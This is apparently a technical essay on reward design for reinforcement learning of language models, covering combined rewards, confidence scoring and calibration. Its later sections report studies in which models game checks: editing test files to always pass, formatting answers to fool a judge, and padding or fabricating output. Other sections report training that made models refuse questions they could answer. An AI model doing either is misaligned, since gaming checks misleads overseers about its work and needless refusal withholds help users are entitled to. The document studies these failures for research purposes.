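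Ranking the wrong answers helped more than ranking the right ones. On the hard-to-check problems, accuracy was 62.2% with neither ranking, 65.2% with only the right answers ranked, and 68.4% with only the wrong answers ranked. Some "wrong" answers were probably right answers that the program had failed to recognise, and ranking the wrong answers also gave the model a signal from groups in which every answer failed.

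HERO is also easiest to hack in those groups. GRPO's normalisation stretches the narrow range from −0.05 to 0.05 to full size, so the reward model's scores alone determine which responses are reinforced. When Tao and colleagues trained on the reward model alone with hard-to-check problems, the average reward-model score rose from below 5 to above 30 in the first 100 steps, while accuracy on MATH problems fell from around 75% at step 50 to below 20% at step 100, and then almost to zero. HERO avoided such a collapse when trained on hard-to-check problems, but its lead on hard-to-check tests shrank to about 2 points. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that HERO needs a reasonably accurate checker and that a policy may still exploit the reward model's biases within the limits.

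### Requiring every score to be good

Some qualities have no obvious order of priority. A chat model should be both helpful and harmless, for example, and neither is a natural precondition for rewarding the other. A minimum rule uses the lowest score as the reward, so a high score on one quality can't make up for a low score on another. But it gives no credit for improving anything except the weakest quality, requires scores on a common scale, and lets the harshest grader determine most rewards.

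Wang and colleagues developed a softer version in 2024. They call an answer "good" on some quality if a person would prefer it to a reference answer. They estimate the probability of this as $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, the same S-curve that Fu and colleagues used as a reward. If the judgements on different qualities are independent for a given answer, the probability that it is good on all of them is the product of the separate probabilities.

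Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each answer by $e^{R/\beta}$. To favour answers in line with their probability of being good on everything, the reward should therefore be the logarithm of that product:

$$R = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i - r_i^{\text{ref}}\big)$$

Suppose one answer has a 90% chance of being good on each of two qualities, while another has a 45% chance on the first and a 99% chance on the second. Adding the raw scores rates the answers equally, because the second answer's very high score on one quality offsets its low score on the other. Adding the log-sigmoids of the scores is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 81% for the first answer and 45% for the second. With β = 1, this favours the first answer by a factor of 1.8.

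The logarithm also changes where the incentive is strongest. Fu and colleagues' S-curve is nearly flat for answers that score far below or far above the reference, while the log-sigmoid curve is nearly flat only for those far above. The log-sigmoid curve's slope is 0.98 at four points below the reference, 0.5 at the reference and 0.02 at four points above, so training concentrates on the worst answers and on each answer's weakest quality.

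Wang and colleagues tested the method on a small PaLM 2 model, with one reward model for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. An answer counted as a success only if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities. The log-sigmoid sum did better than the best weighted sum of raw scores. It also did better when they picked the highest-reward answer from several, and when the trained model stayed close to the starting model. Hacking is rare in those two cases, so the gain there probably came from a better balance between the two qualities.

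In separate training runs for each quality, models trained on raw scores increasingly wrote their answers as lists or told users to consult a professional, two habits that the reward models overrated. The log-sigmoid reward reduced both. However, one of the two main judges was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, so it may have shared some of their errors. The formula also doesn't protect against errors that the reward models have in common. If a trick makes an answer look both helpful and harmless, both probabilities are too high and so is their product.

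Constraints can combine scores without fixed weights. The designer might ask for the highest accuracy with an average conciseness of at least 0.7. Training then raises the weight on conciseness while the answers are too long and lowers it while they are within the limit. With only the careful and hasty answers from the earlier example to choose from, the best policy gives careful answers 60% of the time, for an accuracy of 46%. The weight on conciseness settles at 0.2 relative to a weight of 1 on accuracy, because both kinds of answer then earn the same score. In the original weighted sum, the relative weight was 0.33, so hasty answers scored higher.

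The designer still has to choose the limit. Wang and colleagues note that an earlier constrained method, by Moskovitz and colleagues (2023), needed access to the true quality of outputs to find the right thresholds. A constraint also works like a pass mark, because the policy gains nothing from being more concise than the limit requires. When conciseness reduces accuracy, the policy's average conciseness therefore settles at the limit. This is fine for a limit on cost or length, but not for a quality the designer wants to keep improving.

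## Scoring confidence so that guessing stops paying

Adding a conciseness score can make a less accurate policy score higher overall, but a score for the model's stated confidence can avoid this problem. With the right formula, the sum of the accuracy and confidence scores provably rewards both choosing the most likely answer and honestly stating how likely it is to be correct.

### The incentive to guess

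Suppose a user asks for someone's birthday, and the model's best candidate has a 30% chance of being right. If a right answer scores 1 and anything else scores 0, giving that date scores 0.3 on average and "I don't know" scores 0. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

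A margin can't help here, because a date is simply right or wrong, and a lucky guess earns as much as a known fact.

Benchmarks create the same incentive to guess when developers use them to choose between models. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks. Nine marked answers right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave it partial credit.

### Confidence targets

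Their remedy is to add a confidence target *t* to each question. The instructions tell the model to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. A right answer earns 1 and "I don't know" earns 0. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

This is positive when *p* is above *t*, negative when it is below, and zero when the two are equal, so the break-even point is *t*. With a target of 75%, answers at the break-even point are right three times for every time they are wrong. One wrong answer must therefore lose as many points as three right answers gain.

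| Chance of being right | *t* = 0, no penalty | *t* = 0.5, penalty 1 | *t* = 0.75, penalty 3 | *t* = 0.9, penalty 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −1.80 | −6.00 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 | −3.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The 2025 paper prints the penalty for 75% as 2, but its formula gives 3. Awarding *t* points for abstaining, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one creates the same incentive as the penalty. The 30% guess then averages 0.3 points, compared with 0.75 for "I don't know".

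Stating the confidence target matters because the right amount of caution depends on the use. A model whose caution suits a penalty of 1 answers too often when the penalty is 9. If the question states the target, the best policy for any target is to answer whenever the model's confidence exceeds it.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5, using the 4,326 factual questions in SimpleQA. They also tried a safeguard in which the model answers twice and abstains if the answers disagree. Under ordinary marking, the safeguard reduced both errors and accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With stated penalties, it raised every model's score at every penalty. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. Without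 the safeguard, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by never answering. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

### Learning to refuse too much

These were tests of finished models. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) shows that using the same penalties as a training reward can go wrong. Suppose a model answers half its training questions with 95% accuracy and the other half with 20%, and a wrong answer loses 3 points. Answering scores an average of 0.8 on the easy questions and −2.2 on the hard ones. The best policy answers only the easy half and averages 0.4 overall. But answering everything averages −0.7, so if the parameters that control abstention affect all questions together, the first updates push the model to abstain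 on all of them.

The model may then be unable to recover. If it answers with probability *a*, the effect of the reward on the log-odds of answering is proportional to *a*(1 − *a*), which is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.001 when it answers once in a thousand times. The effect of the KL penalty contains the same factor, so it shrinks too. Meanwhile, the average reward rises from −0.7 towards 0, which looks like progress on a training chart.

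Che and colleagues produced this collapse in a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. On 500 held-out questions that the model could answer well, its median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008 within ten training steps. When forced to answer, it was still right 94–97% of the time. Removing the reward signal from the hard questions prevented the collapse in all three paired runs. A 7-billion-parameter model also collapsed within ten steps and began to recover only after more than 6,000 steps, but the researchers ran that experiment only once. They built the question mix so that answering everything would lose points, and a training set with fewer hard questions might avoid the problem.

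GRPO's normalisation can also move the break-even point. Suppose 15 of 16 responses abstain and one answers. The answer's advantage is +3.87 if it is right and −3.87 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 or 9. When answers are this rare, training therefore encourages any answer with a better than 50% chance of being right, even if the designer set the penalty at 9 to require 90%. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation avoids this.

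Early in training, the same normalisation can favour abstaining too strongly. *KARL* (2026) points out that if a group contains only wrong answers and abstentions, the abstentions get a positive advantage even if their reward is only slightly higher. Once every response in a group is an abstention, the group provides no training signal. *TIAR* (2026) proposes adjusting the reward for abstaining to the model's success rate on each question, from 1 if every attempt fails to −1 if every attempt succeeds. With a reward of 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones, this strengthens the incentives to abstain on hard questions and to answer easy ones, but the break-even point stays at a 50% success rate.

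A fixed target also doesn't account for how much the model might improve. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, study training with a reward of *b* for a response that nobody checks, such as "I don't know", and *r* for an attempt that passes a check. If attempts initially succeed with probability *p*, their average reward is higher than that of unchecked responses when *pr* > *b*. In every run that started with *pr* > *b*, the model kept making attempts, including in runs on school maths problems with an option to abstain.

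Below that point, attempts can continue if their success rate rises quickly enough. In a logic task where *pr* was 95% of *b*, attempts fell at first in all four runs but recovered to between 68% and 85% of responses on the relevant problems. Four control runs rewarded attempts at random at their original success rate, so improving did not increase the reward, and attempts disappeared every time. Bottman and Oblomkov suggest rewarding attempts generously at first and reducing the reward once the model has improved. For confidence targets, that would mean starting with a low *t* and raising it later. They tested the schedule on logic problems, so its value for abstention is uncertain.

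### Rewarding an honest number

The other remedy makes the model answer every question and state a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. A scoring rule turns the stated confidence and the outcome into a loss. The rule is proper if stating the true probability *p* gives the lowest expected loss. The Brier score is a common example. Write *c* = 1 for a right answer and *c* = 0 for a wrong one. The loss is (*q* − *c*)², and its expected value is

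$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on *q*, so the best choice is *q* = *p*. Many sensible-looking rules don't have this property. If the loss were the absolute difference |*q* − *c*|, a model with a 70% chance of being right would minimize its expected loss by reporting 100%. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) identifies two recent confidence rewards that are not proper, one of them based on an absolute difference.

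A proper score alone is not enough, because it also rewards failure that the model can predict. An honest 60% answer has an expected Brier loss of 0.24, while a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0 has no loss at all. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore add the Brier score to correctness, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

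$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

A right answer earns 1 − (1 − *q*)² and a wrong one earns −*q*². Averaging over the two outcomes gives

$$\mathbb{E}[R] = 2pq - q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2$$

Their theorem follows from this expression. For any answer, the reward is highest when *q* = *p*. With honest confidence it equals *p*², which rises with *p*, so the likeliest answer gets the highest reward. The 30% guess gets 0.09 if the model states 30% confidence, but −0.40 if it claims to be certain. Guessing still gets slightly more than an answer with no chance of being right, but overstating confidence lowers the reward. Users can then decide how much confidence to require.

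The RLCR reward is closely related to confidence targets. Suppose the designer draws *t* at random between 0 and 1 and has the model answer whenever its stated confidence *q* exceeds *t*. The reward is 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one, and *t* for abstaining. Averaged over all values of *t*, the reward is *q* + (1 − *q*²)/2 if the model's answer is right and (1 − *q*²)/2 if it is wrong. Doubling these values and subtracting 1 gives exactly the RLCR reward. RLCR therefore in effect tests the model's confidence against every target at once, while a single target tests only whether it falls on the correct side of *t*.

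### Why the score must be bounded

Not every proper score can replace the Brier score. Let λ be the reward for a right answer and *S*(*q*, *c*) the loss. With honest confidence, the expected reward rises with *p* only if

$$S(p,1) - S(p,0) \le \lambda$$

When a wrong answer becomes right, the model gains λ, but its loss changes from *S*(*p*, 0) to *S*(*p*, 1). If the stated confidence *p* is low, the loss increases because the model rated the answer as unlikely to be right. λ must be at least as large as that increase, or the right answer would score worse than the wrong one. For the Brier score, the increase is 1 − 2*p*, which is never more than 1, so λ = 1 is always enough.

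The logarithmic score, whose loss is −log *q* for a right answer and −log(1 − *q*) for a wrong one, is also proper, but the loss for a right answer grows without limit as *q* approaches 0. With λ = 1, an honest answer must be about 65% likely to be right before it scores higher on average than a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. A larger λ shrinks the range of probabilities in which making an answer worse raises the expected score, but no finite value removes it.

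Even with the Brier score, λ = 1 barely works. Because the reward is *p*², raising the chance of being right from 0 to 10% adds only 0.01. Che and colleagues recommend a weight above 1 on correctness. With a weight of 2, the same improvement adds 0.11. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026), which extends RLCR to models that use tools, also argues for a gap between the rewards for right and wrong answers. Under RLCR, both earn 0 if the model states a confidence of 0. With a weight of 2, a right answer always earns at least 1 and a wrong one at most 0.

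### Accuracy and calibration in practice

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO, without dividing by the spread of the rewards or adding a KL penalty. One version was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from two paragraphs. To make some answers uncertain, they removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. A second version was trained on 15,000 maths problems. After each answer, the model wrote an analysis of what might be wrong and then stated its confidence.

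They measured expected calibration error by sorting answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the bands. The classifier in the table is a second model that they trained to estimate whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, trained subject | Calibration error, trained subject | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
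|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA test) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, correctness only, plus classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (maths test) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Maths, correctness only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, correctness only, plus classifier | 72.9% | 0.10 | 52.5% | 0.33 |
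| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

After training on correctness alone, the HotpotQA model was right 63% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37, which is what it would get by claiming near-certainty every time. RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. The correctness-only model still had an error of 0.34 when asked to write the same analysis, while the RLCR model had an error of 0.09 without it.

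The benefit only partly carried over to new tasks. On those tasks, the model was better calibrated than one given ordinary training, but its confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 to 25 percentage points, which is a large gap. It also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

A model can have a low calibration error without being able to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. For example, a model that is right 62% of the time could state 62% for every answer and have no calibration error. AUROC measures this ability as the chance that a right answer has a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half. RLCR raised AUROC from 0.50 to 0.69 on HotpotQA. But *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR and found that calibration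 error fell while AUROC did not rise. Before training, the model nearly always stated one of a few high confidences, so training had few low ones to reinforce.

The theorem describes the best policy, which training may not reach. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues that updates for accuracy and calibration can conflict, so that joint training improves one and worsens the other. Accuracy fell only slightly on the trained subjects, which is little evidence of such a conflict, but on other tasks the maths version was 1.6 points less accurate than the correctness-only model.

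Che and colleagues compared a confidence score with the penalty that had made their model refuse to answer. On the same question mix, they trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model with a weight of 2 on correctness plus the Brier score, and applied a threshold only after training. The share of questions that cleared the threshold rose from 47% to about 80%, and accuracy rose from 43% to 69%. However, they used a small added component to read the confidence from the model's internal state, so the result may not hold for confidence that a model states in words.

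### If the checker makes mistakes

The proofs treat the checker's verdict as the truth. With an imperfect checker, the model scores highest by stating the chance that its answer will pass, rather than the chance that it is right. Suppose the checker passes 20% of wrong answers and fails 10% of right ones. An answer with a 30% chance of being right then passes 41% of the time, so the model should state 41% confidence. If the answer has a 95% chance of being right, the model should state about 87%.

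Damani and colleagues kept only maths problems with numerical answers because errors in checking answers could make training unstable. They used a language model to judge several of the other tasks, so the calibration errors in the table include some of the judge's mistakes. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) used two more judges from different model families to re-mark answers on unfamiliar tasks, which can reveal errors peculiar to one judge but not errors that all three share. Che and colleagues limit their claims to answers that a program can grade. If a judge always passes a certain kind of wrong answer, a model earns the highest reward by giving that kind of answer with a stated confidence of 100%.

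## Hacks that score as well as honest work

Margins, graded scores and combined rewards are as vulnerable to a judge's repeated errors as confidence scores are. They change how much reward each score earns, so an output that tricks the judge into giving it the same score as honest work earns the same reward.

### The share of hacks among passes

Suppose that before training, 20% of a model's answers to a question pass honestly, 5% pass by a hack and 75% fail. With a pass/fail reward and a KL penalty weight of β = 0.2, the tilt formula multiplies the probability of every passing answer by $e^{1/\beta}$, or about 148, before rescaling.

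| Answers | Before training | After multiplying | After rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest passes | 0.20 | 29.7 | 78.4% |
| Hacks | 0.05 | 7.4 | 19.6% |
| Fails | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.0% |

Passes rise from 25% to 98% of answers, and a fifth of them are still hacks. Correct answers therefore rise from 20% to 78% of all answers, while hacks rise from 5% to about 20%. Despite the increase in hacks, this does not count as reward hacking under the stricter definition, which requires true reward to end up lower than it started.

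If the reward also includes a bonus for conciseness, a shorter hack can score higher than honest work. A gate doesn't prevent this, because the hack has already passed the correctness check. If the hack earns 0.1 more, the ratio of hacks to honest passes grows by a factor of $e^{0.1/0.2}$, or 1.65, and the share of hacks rises from 20% to 29%. With a weaker KL penalty, the same bonus raises that share much more.

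| Penalty weight β | Correct answers, no bonus | Correct answers, hack earns 0.1 more | Hacks as a share of passes, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 78% | 70% | 29% |
| 0.1 | 80% | 60% | 40% |
| 0.05 | 80% | 35% | 65% |
| 0.02 | 80% | 3% | 97% |

When β is below about 0.036, training makes the model less accurate. A bonus of only a tenth of a pass can do this because its effect depends on its size relative to β. If honest answers earned the extra 0.1 instead, the share of hacks at β = 0.2 would fall to 13%.

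The formula applies to each question separately, so hard questions are the most vulnerable. If only 0.1% of answers to a question pass honestly and 5% pass by a hack, training at β = 0.2 raises the share of hacks to 87%, even without a bonus.

### When correctness starts to fall

The tilt formula describes an ideal end point at which the mix of passes hasn't changed. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study how the mix changes during training. They assume a fixed checker that passes every correct answer and some wrong ones, and a policy trained by gradient ascent on the pass rate.

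Let *p* be the pass rate and *q* the share of passes that are hacks, so that correct answers make up *p*(1 − *q*) of the total. If the pass rate rises from 50% to 60% while *q* rises from 30% to 40%, correctness edges up from 35% to 36%. If *q* rises to 45% instead, correctness falls to 33%. Moya and colleagues prove that *q* grows exactly when

$$\underbrace{(\bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G)\cdot(\bar{s}_G - \bar{s}_N)}_{\text{leakage}} + \underbrace{q\,\lVert \bar{s}_H - \bar{s}_G \rVert^2}_{\text{hack bias}} > 0$$

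Here $\bar{s}_G$, $\bar{s}_H$ and $\bar{s}_N$ are the directions of parameter change that make correct answers, hacks and rejected answers, respectively, more likely. Hack bias is never negative, and for given directions it increases with *q*, so training favours hacks more strongly when they are more common. Leakage is positive if the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour hacks over correct answers.

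The simplest policy has one correct answer, one hack and one rejected answer, each with its own adjustable parameter. Its leakage is −1 and its hack bias is 2*q*, so hacks' share of the passes grows only if it is already more than half. In a neural network, the three kinds of answer share parameters, so the tipping point can differ from one half.

Moya and colleagues simulated small policies that make a single choice in each situation. When hacks made up 10% of passes at the start, correctness and reward both rose. When they made up 50%, reward rose but correctness fell throughout. At 30%, correctness rose and then fell. This case is the most misleading because early checks would have shown real progress. These percentages are specific to the simulation.

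They also trained a half-billion-parameter language model to replace a string of digits according to given rules. The checker tested only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right last two digits and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint was a hack. The model first learned from a mixture of 30% correct answers, 30% hacks and 40% rejected answers. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the checker accepted 99.4% of its answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct.

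### Random and repeated errors

Random checker errors are much less dangerous. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that they mainly slow learning, as long as the checker passes right answers more often than wrong ones. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) reports that random error rates of up to 20% lowered an 8-billion-parameter model's score on a coding test by about one percentage point or less, though the confidence intervals allow for larger drops.

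A model can learn to cause a checker's errors only if they follow a pattern. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained models to add and subtract decimals, using a checker that made errors the researchers had chosen. Errors that passed wrong answers did lasting harm. When the checker instead rejected right answers in a certain format, the models learned to avoid that format and ended up about as accurate as with a perfect checker.

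One flawed checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one, much like the numerical tolerance for GPU kernels. By about step 50 it was passing nearly every wrong answer, so the model had almost nothing left to learn from and its true accuracy stopped improving. Accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer could be worse. In one comparison, accuracy collapsed with the one-sided checker but only leveled off with the two-sided one, even though the two-sided checker accepted strictly more wrong answers.

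Other checkers passed any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model began its answers with it and still did mostly correct arithmetic, and its accuracy levelled off. When the word was "python", the model wrote code that was never run and made up the output, and its accuracy fell almost to zero. Accuracy could collapse completely even when the checker passed very few wrong answers at the start, so a checker's error rate on the untrained model's answers is a poor guide to what training will do.

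*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more informative test. Models explain why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request, by citing the features of the request that mattered. The program has only 124,416 possible inputs, so the researchers can compute exactly which features mattered and give each explanation a true score. They measured each flawed grader's "selection error", the chance that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counting as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model, which had a true score of 0.73 before this training, against each grader.

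| What the grader checks | Selection error | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Everything, exactly | 0 | 0.87 |
| Everything, but confuses some similar features | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Everything, with 15% random error per feature | 0.14 | 0.66 |
| Whether the explanation cites the features that mattered | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to fix the decision | 0.21 | 0.65 |
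| Only whether the stated decision is right | 0.50 | 0.71 |

The two graders that checked only whether an explanation cited enough features did not penalize extra ones, so the model padded its explanations. One late example cited eight features when only three determined the decision. The grader that checked only the decision had the highest selection error but did less harm than these two, because nearly every answer soon passed and 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal. Random error was harmful here partly because a 15% error rate on each of ten features corrupts about 80% of explanations.

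The direction of these results held up better than their size. Checking only whether the cited features were enough lowered the true score by 0.22 in the original runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 when the researchers repeated the experiment with different software and models.

### A format that fooled the judge

A model can also find an error that nobody planted. *When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes 16 training runs that combined four models with four mixtures of training questions. In one run, Qwen3-4B trained only on HotpotQA questions, and GPT-4o compared each answer with the reference answer. Little changed for about 400 steps. Then the share of answers that GPT-4o judged correct on SimpleQA, a separate set of factual questions, jumped from about 5% to about 95%.

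The model hadn't learned any more facts. It had started to write longer answers with headings, bullet points, bold text and sections labelled "Key context". Su checked a fixed sample of 150 questions at the end of training, on which the judged accuracy was much lower than at the peak:

| Model | Judged correct | Contains the reference answer |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5.3% | 8.0% |
| After training on HotpotQA | 31.3% | 6.7% |

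About 15% of the answers judged correct in Su's results contained the reference answer. Su's summary gives this figure as 6.7%, but in the detailed results 6.7% is the share of all answers that contained it.

Testing on unseen questions from SimpleQA didn't expose the hack, because the judge, GPT-4o, was not new to the model. Repeating the judgement didn't expose it either, because GPT-4o kept making the same mistake. Over five repetitions, the judged accuracy averaged 33.1%, with a standard deviation of less than one percentage point.

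Su then had GPT-4o add headings and bullet points to the untrained model's answers without changing what they claimed. Their judged accuracy on SimpleQA rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. Reformatting the trained model's answers to HotpotQA questions lowered their judged accuracy from 50.7% to 46.7%, which is consistent with training having already found a format that suited the judge. GPT-4o may also have corrected some answers while reformatting them, which would raise the score too.

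Su replaced the long grading prompt, which had many worked examples and rules, with a five-line prompt for judging whether two answers mean the same thing. The hack hasn't reappeared in the many runs since. But it appeared in only one of the original 16 runs, so at that rate it would take about 47 runs without the hack to be 95% sure that the new prompt had made a difference.

### Qualities the checks leave out

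A better judge would have caught GPT-4o's mistake in applying its instructions, but it wouldn't help if the instructions left out something that matters. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer, and the reward is the weighted share that a language model judges the answer to meet. The reward is therefore a combined one, often with many parts.

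Researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and science questions, with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three more capable models checked the results. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated what share, by weight, all three panel members rejected. The panel also rated overall quality on a seven-point scale without seeing the rubric.

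| Measure | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Newly met criteria that the panel rejected, medical | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no trend |
| Newly met criteria that the panel rejected, science | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no trend |
| Change in overall quality, medical | −2.26 | −0.95 |
| Change in overall quality, science | −1.65 | −0.31 |

The judges' most common mistake, in about a third of cases, was accepting an answer that met only one part of a multi-part criterion. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors as the weak one, but quality still fell.

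In the medical run with the strong judge, panel members preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of questions when they used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% without it. Completeness improved by 1.07 points, but factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

The rubrics probably explain much of this. Criteria that reward an answer for including something carried 90.2% of the weight, and those that check for errors or unwanted material carried only 8.6%. Listing every way an answer might mislead or ramble is harder than listing what it should mention. Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test this explanation by changing the weights, and they trained only one run per setting. The panel consisted of language models, which may share some of the training judge's faults.

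Programs that check whether an answer follows instructions leave out even more. If a user asks for an explanation that contains exactly five numbers, a program can count the numbers but can't check whether the answer explains anything. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) report that DeepSeek V4 Pro answered one such request with little more than five numbers. That answer passed the check but scored 2 out of 10 for quality, while the model's answer to the same request without the constraint scored 9.33.

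To bring the missing quality into the reward, they use how probable an answer is, on average per token, given the request without its constraints. An answer that ignores the request should be improbable. Simply rewarding a higher probability failed, because the model learned to repeat phrases, which are very predictable. They therefore put limits on it. Let ℓ be the average log-probability of the answer under the reference model, $\ell_0$ the value for the reference model's own answer to the full request, and $\ell_1$ the value for its answer to the request without constraints. With *v* as the share of constraints met, the reward is

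$$R = \begin{cases} v & \text{if } \ell < \ell_0 \\ v + 0.1 & \text{if } \ell_0 \le \ell \le \ell_1 \text{ and } v > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } \ell > \ell_1 \end{cases}$$

Answers that meet none of the constraints always get 0.

| Training, average of five model settings | Constraint score, out of 100 | Answer quality, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 27.0 | 4.5 |
| Constraint checks only | 44.9 | 3.0 |
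| Constraint checks plus bounded bonus | 34.6 | 4.6 |

The bounded bonus kept answer quality at its original level but lost more than half of the improvement in the constraint score. Combining scores helped here because the extra score gave information about an aspect of the answers that the checker did not measure.

### How rarely a proxy is unhackable

Adding more criteria rarely makes a reward completely safe, because an unhackable proxy must either rank policies exactly as the true reward does or rank them all equally. Skalse and colleagues proved this requirement for a finite number of states and actions, a reward that depends only on the current state and action, and a set of policies that contains an open set. A set meets this last condition if it includes some policy and every policy that a small enough change to its action probabilities would produce.

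The proof is short for policies that can be mixed at random. Suppose one policy is the best on both rewards and another is the worst on both. A mixture uses the best policy with probability λ and the worst otherwise. For any third policy, there is a value of λ at which the mixture matches its true reward and a value at which the mixture matches its proxy reward. If the two values differ, setting λ halfway between them gives a mixture that beats the third policy on one reward and loses to it on the other.

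For example, suppose the grader is perfect, the pass mark is 70, the best summariser always scores 100 and the worst always scores 0. A third summariser that always scores 70 passes every time, like the mixture with λ = 1, but its average quality is the same as that of the mixture with λ = 0.7. The mixture with λ = 0.85 has a higher average quality than the third summariser, at 85, but gets less reward because it passes only 85% of the time. The pair of quality and reward is therefore hackable.

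The theorem still applies if we consider only good policies, because it covers the set of all policies whose reward is within a fixed distance of the maximum. It also covers the set of all policies that are nearly deterministic.

Finite sets of policies, by contrast, always allow some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. Rewarding the cleaning robot for the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen is an example, provided the robot either always or never cleans each room. If it can also choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. Cleaning only the attic, 60% of the time, earns more proxy reward (0.6) than always cleaning the kitchen and cleaning the attic half the time (0.5), but the first policy has a true value of only 0.6, compared with 1.5 for the second.

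A language model doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions. It has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts to continue, so it can't make every small change to its probabilities independently. The theorem is a reason to expect gaps in a combined reward, but it is a poor guide to how much harm they will do.

### Telling hacks from honest work

A designer needs information beyond the reward to separate hacks from honest work that earns the same reward. Moya and colleagues prove a version of this for pass/fail checkers. Two situations can have the same checker and the same training run, even though every accepted answer is correct in one and some are hacks in the other. The complete record of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients is the same in both, so any alarm based only on that record goes off equally often in both. A KL penalty also uses only this information, so it can't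 be guaranteed to reduce hacks while sparing correct answers. People who read the answers can do better because they know something about what a correct answer looks like.

Moya and colleagues audit accepted answers to find out whether they are really correct. They then adjust each update to make the hacks found by the audits less likely, leaving out the part of the adjustment that would change the overall pass rate. In the digit task, auditing every accepted answer raised final correctness from 2.2% to 97.2%, and auditing a quarter of them raised it to 95.2%. The audits were always right and the hack was always the same, so the method would probably work less well with fallible human auditors and varied hacks.

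Audits can also estimate how common hacks are. If 300 randomly chosen passes include no hacks, the true share is probably below 1%. Even a share that small may be too high. In *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026), models had to combine given numbers to reach a target and write the solution in a program file, but they could also edit the file that tested it. The researchers first trained them on about 15,600 worked examples from another model. All of the examples passed the test, but about 1.2% did so by cheating, for instance by making the test always return "true". After reinforcement learning, one 7-billion-parameter Qwen model cheated on more than 96% of problems. Without the worked examples, only two of eight models learned to cheat.

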